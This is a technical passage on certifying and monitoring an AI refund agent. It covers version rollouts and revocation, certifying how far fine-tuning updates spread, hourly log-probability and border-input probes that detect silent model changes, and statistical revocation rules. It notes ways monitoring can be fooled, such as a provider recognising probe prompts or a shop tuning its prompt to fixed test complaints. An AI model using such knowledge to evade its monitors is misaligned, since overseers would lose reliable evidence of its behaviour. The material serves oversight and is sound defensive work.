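Choosing tests is easier if each one has a recorded purpose. Tuan and Sanyal describe software that generates tests for each of an industry's regulations and business metrics, and for each action the agent is permitted to take. Every regulation gets at least one test where the agent should apply it and one where the agent should notice a violation, plus tests just above and below any numerical threshold. Every permitted action gets its own attack tests. A new action or regulation therefore adds an identifiable group of tests.

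Tuan and Sanyal also require more tests and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. Their scale runs from an agent that only makes suggestions to one that acts alone and reports afterwards. Under this rule, if the shop no longer required an employee to approve large refunds, the agent would need more testing even if its model and tools stayed the same.

The new key pair in step 4 is easy to skip, but if copy B kept its old key, both the old and the new certificate would match that key. B could then run version 2 while presenting the certificate for version 1, until that certificate expired or the payment company learned it had been revoked.

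### Three changes to the refund agent

Suppose the prompt contains "dolars" and the shop corrects it. The laboratory sees that only the prompt's hash has changed, and somebody reads the edit. The laboratory then runs the old and new builds on 300 stored complaints. If no decision changes, it can be 95 percent confident that the correction alters fewer than about 1 percent of decisions on complaints like these. It should also run the old build twice to measure how often decisions change without any edit. These checks could take an hour in total.

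Somebody has to read the edit because an equally small correction can change a rule. Changing "30 days" to "3 days" removes only one character, and testing on a stored set with few late complaints might not reveal the difference. Edits to numbers, dates or words such as "not" therefore belong in a stricter class.

Next, the shop adds a tool that issues discount codes worth up to 50 dollars each. The laboratory tests whether customers can talk the agent into issuing codes they aren't entitled to. It also has to repeat the refund tests, because the agent now has two ways to give money away. A customer who demands 300 dollars could receive a 200-dollar refund and two 50-dollar codes without either tool exceeding its limit. The laboratory should ask for a cap on the combined value of refunds and codes per order. The payment company's check wouldn't catch this, because it covers the refund but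 not the codes. Until the tests are finished, the shop can keep running the old build under its old certificate.

Suppose the model provider announces that it will withdraw the agent's model in 60 days and offers a successor. The laboratory has to repeat every test. It also needs new reference samples for behavioural checks and, if the provider supplies hardware quotes, new reference values. The shop will probably want to adjust the prompt for the new model. Testing the successor with the old prompt first would help the laboratory tell whether the model or the prompt caused a new fault.

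The other two changes can wait for the laboratory, but this one has a deadline, because after the withdrawal the shop has no certified build it can run. The laboratory can set the old certificate to expire by the withdrawal date, which reduces the risk that someone mistakes it for permission to use the successor. In the self-hosted version, the shop has its own copy of the old weights and can take as long as it needs.

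### Running two versions and going back

The shop would normally update copy B first and leave copy A on version 1. For a few days, the payment company then receives requests from two builds with different fingerprints but the same lasting identifier. It has to accept both, so the issuer shouldn't retire version 1 on the day it approves version 2. At ten refunds an hour, copy B makes 300 decisions in 30 hours, which gives about a 95 percent chance that a fault affecting 1 percent of decisions will appear at least once. A week of overlap is therefore generous.

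The two versions can still affect each other during the overlap. If both read and write the same notes about customers, a mistaken note from version 2 can cause errors in version 1, which the laboratory tested without such notes. The shop can prevent this by giving each version its own notes until the rollout ends. It should also keep each conversation on one version, so that a customer can't reconnect to get an answer from the other.

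If copy B performs badly, the shop will want to restore version 1. While version 1 still has valid certificates, the laboratory only has to issue one for B's new key. If the laboratory has already retired version 1, whether it can issue a new certificate depends on why. RFC 5280, the standard for X.509 certificates, lists "superseded" as a reason for revocation. The laboratory can reissue a certificate for a superseded build after checking that its surroundings, such as the refund rules and the order database, haven't changed in the meantime.

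If the issuer withdrew version 1 because of a security flaw, going back would restore the flaw, and the laboratory should refuse. An attacker may want to restore the flaw, and could do so by installing the old build on a machine that still has an unexpired certificate for it. The payment company can defend itself by keeping a minimum version number for each identifier and refusing anything below it, even when it can't reach the issuer for a revocation check. Once the provider has withdrawn a hosted model, there may be no earlier version to restore.

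### Certifying a declared range of change

Retesting everything after each round of fine-tuning is expensive, so an issuer might prefer to certify that an update changed the agent only where the developer had said it would. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a way to measure this for language models. Before training, the developer declares a region *E* of inputs where decisions may change, for example "questions about medicine", and publishes a hash of the declaration. Every changed decision outside *E* counts as leakage:

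λ = share of inputs outside *E* on which the old and new models decide differently.

The developer has to declare *E* first, because otherwise they could define it to include whatever had changed. The certificate also has to state how much of the traffic falls inside *E*, since an update declared to affect everything has no leakage.

A limit on the total amount of change wouldn't work, because a useful update is meant to change some decisions. In one of Usama and Qadir's updates, *E* covered 8.9 percent of the traffic, and 23.7 percent of decisions there changed. Those changes alone affected 2.1 percent of all decisions, so an overall limit of 2 percent would have rejected the update for changes it was meant to make.

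To measure leakage, the auditor runs both models on real traffic outside *E* and counts the differences. Nobody has to know the correct answers. If *t* inputs produce no difference, the upper bound on λ is at most

ln((*t* + 1)/α) / *t*,

where α is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With α at 5 percent, 451 inputs without a change are enough to certify a limit of 2 percent. A second test, which requires the auditor to fix the limit in advance, needs only 172, close to the theoretical minimum of 149.

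Both tests remain valid if the auditor watches the count and stops as soon as the result is good enough, but an ordinary confidence bound does not. In a simulation, Usama and Qadir recomputed such a bound after every five inputs, and it wrongly certified 33 percent of updates whose leakage was right at the limit, despite a nominal error rate of 5 percent.

They then fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. Training on medical questions changed 9.9 percent of Qwen's decisions on other subjects and 15.9 percent of Llama's. Ordinary accuracy scores did not show these changes. Qwen's accuracy outside medicine rose by only 1.1 points, because new errors and new correct answers mostly cancelled out.

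Another update taught the models to file science and technology news under business. It changed 21.8 percent of Qwen's decisions outside news classification and 30.5 percent of Llama's. "Business" was always option C in the training questions, and more than four-fifths of the changed answers elsewhere moved to C, so the models had partly learned to choose that letter. Shuffling the options reduced the changes to 7.9 and 11.4 percent, still far too many for a laboratory to repeat only the tests about news. In a larger, 72-billion-weight version of Qwen, the original news update changed 13.8 to 15.1 percent of decisions outside news classification.

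Usama and Qadir reduced leakage with a method they call anchoring. During training, the developer also gives the model ordinary prompts from outside *E* and penalises it for departing from the old model's answers:

training loss = loss on the new task + β · KL(old answers, new answers),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, leakage from the medical update fell to 3.3 percent for Qwen and 5.2 percent for Llama, and leakage from the news update fell to 1.6 and 2.7 percent. None of the updates made with plain fine-tuning (using LoRA, a common low-cost method) could earn a certificate with a limit of 5 percent. Anchored versions of the medical, legal and news updates earned one on both models, although Llama's medical update needed a stronger penalty to get below the limit.

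### Four updates in a row

The bounds in these certificates add up over a sequence of updates. If the first and last models disagree on an input outside every declared region, at least one update must have changed the decision there. The total change outside all the regions is therefore at most the sum of the changes each update made outside its own region. At 5 percent per update, this bound reaches 100 percent after 20 updates and is uninformative from then on.

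Usama and Qadir tested the idea by applying a medical, a legal, a news and a factual update in turn. The factual update taught the model 400 altered facts mixed with 400 true ones. The table compares the final models with the originals on inputs outside all four declared regions:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed, plain updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Decisions changed, anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
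| Certified limit for the anchored sequence, adding up the steps | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Certified limit for the anchored sequence, comparing first and last models directly | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Usama and Qadir call this accumulated change "scope drift", although each update here is declared and would change the fingerprint. The direct comparison gives a much tighter limit than the sum, so the laboratory should keep a copy of the model it originally tested. Anchoring reduced the gain from the factual update from 44.8 to 32.4 points on Qwen and from 60.2 to 51.7 on Llama.

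An average can also hide a group of inputs on which an update changed most decisions. When Usama and Qadir trained the models only on altered facts, the anchored versions changed 5.3 percent of Qwen's decisions outside the declared region and 7.3 percent of Llama's. But they changed 89 to 90 percent of decisions on questions about neighbouring subjects, which the update was supposed to leave alone.

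Suppose 3 percent of the shop's complaints come from customers abroad. An update that reversed every decision about them would add only 3 percentage points to the average and could still pass a 5 percent limit. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring important groups in advance and certifying each one separately. To collect 451 complaints from customers abroad, the shop would need about 15,000 complaints in total, which is two months of copy B's work. The laboratory could write realistic complaints instead. The average also counts every changed decision equally, whether it concerns 5 dollars or 200, and whether the new decision is better or worse.

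The method works best for short, clear-cut decisions. Rounding changes some answers even when the model stays the same. In these tests, it changed 0.7 percent of Qwen's multiple-choice decisions and just under 1 percent of Llama's. It changed 4.0 to 6.8 percent of final answers to mathematics problems solved step by step. In open-ended chat, it changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of responses, and no update could earn a certificate. If the refund agent reasons at length before it approves or refuses, its decisions may vary too much for a 5 percent limit. Usama and Qadir did not test any agents with tools.

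The shop could still use the comparison when its provider offers a successor model, because the auditor needs only the decisions of both models. The provider would have to do the anchoring, since it happens during training.

### How the law treats planned changes

Regulators who approve a product before sale also have to decide which later changes require a new approval. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change after a system goes on the market is substantial if the initial assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the purpose for which the system was assessed also counts.

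The same paragraph makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to such a system aren't substantial if the company that supplies it had already determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. It is less clear how this applies to an agent whose operator replaces one finished model with another, because that agent doesn't learn in the ordinary sense. The operator would have to rely on the general definition and show that the replacement was planned for in the initial assessment or that it didn't affect compliance. Showing that it didn't affect compliance means repeating many of the tests that a new assessment would require.

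Under Article 25, a business that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the supplier's legal duties. If a bank bought a credit-scoring agent and gave it new powers, the bank could become responsible for the whole agent. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, since refunds aren't among the high-risk uses the Act lists.

These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Under Article 111, most systems already on the market when the duties begin will be covered only after a significant change to their design, which gives operators a reason to put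 off large updates.

United States law has a more detailed arrangement for medical devices. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device doesn't work as intended.

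The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The changes should be specific enough for the manufacturer to verify. For example, a plan could cover retraining a scan-reading program on images from a new type of scanner, but would probably not cover replacing the program with a model that doesn't exist yet.

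Section 515C also guards against small changes adding up to a large departure from what the FDA reviewed. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan.

The European test for an update concerns compliance and purpose, and the American one concerns consistency with an approved plan. Neither requires evidence that the update changed behaviour only where the developer had declared it would, although Usama and Qadir write that both sets of rules presuppose it. An update could change many decisions outside its declared region and still comply with either set, if the new decisions were acceptable. A low leakage figure would be useful evidence in both cases, but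 it couldn't replace a test of whether the device or agent still works safely.

The laboratory could adopt the American arrangement for the refund agent without waiting for a law. Its certificate could include a plan that allows spelling corrections and security patches, requires each new build to pass tests on the 300 stored complaints, and limits how far a build can differ from the one the laboratory originally tested. An automated issuer could then approve these changes within the hour, and the laboratory's staff would have time for new tools and models.

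## Detecting drift when the fingerprint has not changed

A plan for updates covers the changes that the shop declares. But the refund agent can also start making different decisions while every entry in its manifest stays the same, and then nobody submits a new build for testing. Drift of this kind can have several causes:

| Cause | Example for the refund agent | Check most likely to reveal it |
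|---|---|---|
| Accumulated memory | The agent saves a note that customers who mention a lawyer need no proof of purchase | Stored test complaints, run with a copy of the live memory |
| New retrieved data | Somebody enters wrong delivery dates in the order database | Review of live decisions |
| Changed tool backend | The courier that supplies tracking data starts marking parcels as delivered when they reach the depot | Review of live decisions |
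| Provider's change behind the same model name | The provider compresses the weights to save money | Frequent probes of the model |
| Fault in the serving software | Some requests reach a wrongly configured server | Frequent probes, if the fault affects enough requests |
| New mix of users | The shop starts selling furniture, which often arrives damaged | Review of live decisions, sorted by type of complaint |

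Running its own copy of the model protects the shop from a provider's changes, but not from the other causes.

### Six faults at one provider

Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two periods in which its models or products got worse without anyone intending it. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that serve Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes Anthropic made in March and April 2026 to products including Claude Code, its coding agent.

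| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Misconfigured servers inserted wrong characters, such as Thai words in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration | 25 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 10 and 18 |
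| A new default made the model reason less before answering | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent. Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident's entry on its public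 status page, lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began.

When an average of 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the rate for one customer can be much higher. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to get the same server again. The refund agent could have performed badly for a week while a laboratory testing from its own account saw nothing unusual. Probes should therefore go through the shop's account, by the same route as real complaints.

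The 2026 faults, by contrast, were in the software and settings around the model, and Anthropic says its API was unaffected. A shop that called the API from its own harness would not have been affected by them. A shop that built its agent on Anthropic's toolkit might have been, but a fingerprint covering the toolkit's code and prompts could have shown that something had changed. That would have been a weak warning, because most releases are harmless.

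Anthropic had tested the prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem, but broader testing later showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. The deleted reasoning was not caught in code reviews, automated tests or employees' use of the product, and finding the cause took more than a week.

According to InfoQ (2026), a user named Stella Laurenzo found signs of the problem in logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report, though the symptoms match closely. A shop could use its existing logs in a similar way, for example to track how often the refund agent looks up an order before paying.

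### Monitoring a hosted model

Other providers' models change too, and often nobody announces it. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a cheap way to notice. Some services return, along with each token, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates. The monitor sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records these values. They vary slightly from one request to the next, so the monitor averages them over a number of requests and computes

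S = average over tokens of | mean log probability now − mean log probability before |.

To judge whether S is unusually large, the test pools the old and new samples, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a split gives a value at least as large as S.

The method has two practical limits. Only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned log probabilities, and a provider could recognise a lone "x" and treat it specially.

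*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its answers alone. When two tokens are tied for most likely at temperature zero, rounding decides between them, so repeated requests return sometimes one and sometimes the other. Even a small change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model returns the same token every time. The paper calls prompts that produce such ties "border inputs". It proves that as the temperature approaches zero, the best possible test for a change becomes extremely sensitive when there is a tie and almost useless when one token leads.

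The monitor finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping five that get more than one answer. It then samples each one 50 times as a reference and three times at every later check. About three-quarters of the 131 services tested had at least one border input.

Both studies tested their methods on small open-weight models that the researchers had deliberately altered. In the table, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

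| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The first and last rows come from the 2025 study, which used five models, and the other two come from the 2026 study, which used nine, so small differences in accuracy mean little. The differences in cost do matter, because a shop could afford hourly monitoring with either of the new methods but probably wouldn't pay hundreds of dollars a year to monitor with algebra questions.

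The 2025 study also monitored 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. That is 0.86 changes per service per year, but the rate differed widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2, and OpenAI's services had none in a combined 6.9 years of observation. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one. Two didn't answer and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

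The border-input monitor checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One has independent confirmation, because the provider, Together AI, announced in its changelog that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model would now go to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A customer who did not read the changelog and checked only the model name in its own requests would have missed the change.

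Neither method would reliably have caught the routing fault in its first weeks. If 0.8 percent of requests go wrong at random, a monitor that sends 24 requests a day has an 18 percent chance each day of hitting the fault at least once, and one odd answer in 24 wouldn't set off an alarm.

Gradual drift is also hard to detect with the alarm rule in the 2025 study, which compares each day with the day before. A certificate needs a comparison with the day of certification, so the laboratory should keep the original samples and compare new ones with them as well.

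### Same system, same safety

These monitors are sensitive enough to detect changes that don't matter. New GPUs or a new version of the serving software can shift a model's probabilities without changing any refunds. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed. Chauvin and colleagues attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer.

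An agent can also become less safe without changing at all. Suppose it wrongly pays 1 percent of ordinary returns and 8 percent of disputed deliveries, and disputes made up 10 percent of complaints when the laboratory tested it:

0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 8% = 1.7%.

A certificate that promises at most 2 percent wrong refunds is then correct. If a new courier loses more parcels and disputes rise to 30 percent of complaints, the rate becomes

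0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 8% = 3.1%.

The certificate's guarantee no longer holds, even though the weights, prompt, memory and tools are the same and the model answers every probe as it did before.

The laboratory has to ask separately whether the running system is still the one it tested and whether it is still as safe as it was. If the system has changed, the laboratory can't assume the old test results still apply and should retest, though the new version may be just as good. If the error rate has risen, the payment company needs protection whatever the cause.

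### A monitoring procedure

For the refund agent, the laboratory and the shop could agree on six steps:

1. **Baseline.** During certification, the laboratory saves the 300 stored complaints with several answers to each, reference samples for the model probes, and the error rate for each type of complaint.
2. **Model probes.** Every hour, a monitor sends border inputs to the provider through the shop's account.
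3. **Fixed tests.** Every day, the whole agent answers 30 of the stored complaints, with a read-only copy of its current memory and without access to real money.
4. **Live sample.** Every month, reviewers check 200 real decisions that the laboratory has picked at random.
5. **Thresholds.** The laboratory measures how much the results vary when nothing has changed, and sets each alarm above that level.
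6. **Responses.** Both sides write down in advance which result leads to a retest, a suspension or a revocation.

The fixed tests use the same complaints each time, so a difference in the results points to the agent or the services it relies on. Thirty tests a day add about an eighth to copy B's workload of 240 decisions, while running all 300 every day would more than double it. The copy of the live memory is important because an agent with an empty memory would never show the effect of a bad note.

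The live sample is the only step that measures whether the agent keeps the promise in its certificate. The sample has to be random. Users' complaints helped Anthropic find its faults, but customers won't complain about getting money they weren't owed, so a shop that reviewed only disputed decisions could miss that its agent had started overpaying.

After an alarm, an investigator has to find the cause. The inventory that Dutta and Moharir propose records whether an agent logs its retrievals, tool calls and memory entries, and how long it keeps those logs. If the shop discards them after a week, the investigator may be unable to tell whether a bad memory entry or a fault at the provider caused the alarm.

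The responses need to be settled before an alarm goes off, because an alarm costs the shop money and the shop will be tempted to argue that this particular one doesn't count.

### Nine wrong refunds in 200

Suppose the certificate promises at most 2 percent wrong refunds and reviewers find 9 in a sample of 200, or 4.5 percent. Chance affects any sample, so the laboratory needs a range of true error rates that fit this result. The Wilson interval gives one. For an observed rate p̂ in *n* cases, its two ends are

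[ p̂ + z²/2*n* ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + z²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + z²/*n*),

with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*), works badly for rare errors. With no errors in the sample, it gives a range of exactly 0 to 0, as if 200 good decisions proved that the agent never fails.

| Wrong refunds in 200 | 95% interval | Promise of at most 2% |
|---|---|---|
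| 0 | 0% to 1.9% | Confirmed |
| 1 | 0.1% to 2.8% | Undecided |
| 4 | 0.8% to 5.0% | Undecided |
| 7 | 1.7% to 7.0% | Undecided |
| 8 | 2.04% to 7.7% | Refuted, just |
| 9 | 2.4% to 8.3% | Refuted |

With 9 errors, the whole interval lies above 2 percent, so the claim fails. With 4 errors, the observed rate is exactly 2 percent, but the true rate could be less than half that or more than twice as high. The result neither confirms nor refutes the claim, and the laboratory shouldn't report it as a pass.

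A larger sample narrows the interval. With 8 errors in 800 decisions, it runs from 0.5 to just under 2.0 percent, which confirms the promise. Copy B makes 800 decisions in less than four days, but reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 67 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1 percent of correct decisions as errors, they add about two errors to every 200 decisions.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

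Even a test that rarely gives a false alarm will give many if the laboratory repeats it often enough. An agent whose true error rate is exactly 2 percent meets the promised rate, but it has a 4.9 percent chance of making 8 or more errors in a sample of 200. If the laboratory revoked the certificate whenever that happened, the agent would have about a 46 percent chance of losing it within a year with monthly tests, and a 93 percent chance with weekly tests.

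The laboratory could raise the threshold, but it would then miss more real problems. A better rule is to treat the first failure as a reason to take a second, larger sample. The table compares three rules for monthly tests:

| Rule | Wrongly revoked within a year (true rate 2%) | Caught in any one month (true rate 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke at 8 errors in 200 | 46% | 55% |
| Revoke at 11 errors in 200 | 3% | 18% |
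| Suspend at 8 in 200, then revoke at 24 in a fresh 800 | 2% | 52% |

With two stages, the laboratory almost never revokes a good certificate and still catches nearly as many bad ones as with the first rule. It needs the extra reviewing only after a failure. Suspension is also easy to reverse, since RFC 5280 has a revocation reason, "certificateHold", that the issuer can later lift. During the hold, the shop could send refunds to an employee for approval, and the decisions would still provide the fresh sample.

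Automatic monitors need even more caution because they run so often. An hourly check with a 1 percent false alarm rate would give about 88 false alarms a year. In their live monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

Border inputs have the same problem. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests all return the same one 25 percent of the time, even when nothing has changed. To deal with this, Chauvin and colleagues average over five prompts and, for live services, count only shifts that last at least four days. Copy B makes 960 decisions in four days, so for the refund agent, a shift should trigger a run of the full set of stored complaints on the same day. A false alarm would do little harm.

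A control chart uses the reviewed decisions more efficiently than separate monthly tests, because evidence carries over from one month to the next. The 2025 study suggests one common type, CUSUM, as a possible improvement to its own alarm. For refunds, the laboratory would update a running score after each reviewed decision:

new score = max(0, old score + *x* − 0.029),

where *x* is 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a correct one. The constant 0.029 suits a test of 2 percent against 4 percent. At a true rate of 2 percent, the score keeps falling back towards zero. At 4 percent, it climbs by about 1.1 for every 100 decisions until it crosses the alarm level, which the laboratory can set by simulating an agent that is right at its limit.

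### Who has to prove what at a retest

These rules let the agent keep its certificate until the evidence shows that it has broken its promise. The protocol in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) instead requires fresh evidence to keep a certificate. It certifies words that two agents share, such as "high-risk", because one agent may understand a word more broadly than the other. Both agents judge the same events, and a word is certified if the upper Wilson bound on their rate of contradiction is below a threshold. To recertify a word, the protocol recomputes the bound on a new sample of recent events. It revokes the certificate if the bound is above the threshold or if too few events gave a usable comparison.

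In a simulated test, one agent's use of a word began to drift. Without recertification, disagreement on certified words rose from 2.2 to 4.6 percent. Recertification removed the drifted word, and disagreement returned to about 2 percent.

A strict rule like this needs large samples. For the refund agent, it would mean revoking the certificate unless the upper bound was at most 2 percent. Even with the slightly more lenient one-sided bound, a sample of 200 would pass only if it had no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 1 percent would fail 87 percent of the time, and would need a sample of about 1,300 to pass nine times in ten. The simulation shows the same effect: when the two agents followed identical rules and differed only by a little random noise, the protocol certified on average only 3.8 of their 6 words.

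The strict rule makes sense when the laboratory first issues a certificate, because nobody has relied on the certificate yet and the shop can wait for a larger sample. Applying the rule every month to 200 decisions would mostly penalize good agents because their samples are small. An issuer could reasonably still apply it monthly to agents that can do serious damage, if somebody pays for the reviews.

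The fresh sample is a good idea under either rule, because a shop that sees the same 300 complaints every month can adjust its prompt until the agent handles those 300 well. Recent cases also reflect the current mix of customers.

### Retest intervals and expiry

AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires outside experts to evaluate an agent's made-up answers "at least every 3 months" (requirement D002, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*). CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the same interval for outside tests of out-of-scope answers and other high-risk outputs. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC, the organisation behind the standard, describes the standard itself as "refreshed quarterly".

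Three months is a sensible minimum for expensive expert tests, but quarterly tests are likely to miss sudden faults. All six of Anthropic's faults lasted less than three months. A test on one random day each quarter would have had about a 38 percent chance of falling during the longest fault and a 4 percent chance of falling during the shortest. The laboratory should therefore test at a fixed interval and bring the next test forward when the model probes or the stored complaints raise an alarm.

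Another way to limit the harm from drift is to give the agent less authority at a time. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, propose a separate, short-lived certificate for each user request. A gateway derives it from the request and checks every tool call against it. If a customer complains about order 1041, the certificate might allow one refund on that order and nothing else. It is valid only while

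request hash matches ∧ user and session match ∧ versions match ∧ time < expiry ∧ not revoked.

The certificate can expire at a set time or after a set number of conversation turns, and the agent then can't use it for new calls. This helps with drift within a conversation, where the agent's plan gradually moves away from what the customer asked for. The certificate is also tied to the versions of the permission policy and the tool list, so a recorded change to either one ends it early. Zhu and Wang's prototype implements expiry and revocation, but not version binding, which is part of the target design.

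For refunds, the gateway could also end the certificate as soon as the payment goes through, which would stop the agent from paying the same order twice. The certificate doesn't show whether the customer deserved the refund, so an agent with a bad note in its memory could still approve a false claim on order 1041. The agent would need a new certificate for each further order, and the payment company can stop accepting those as soon as the laboratory suspends the agent.
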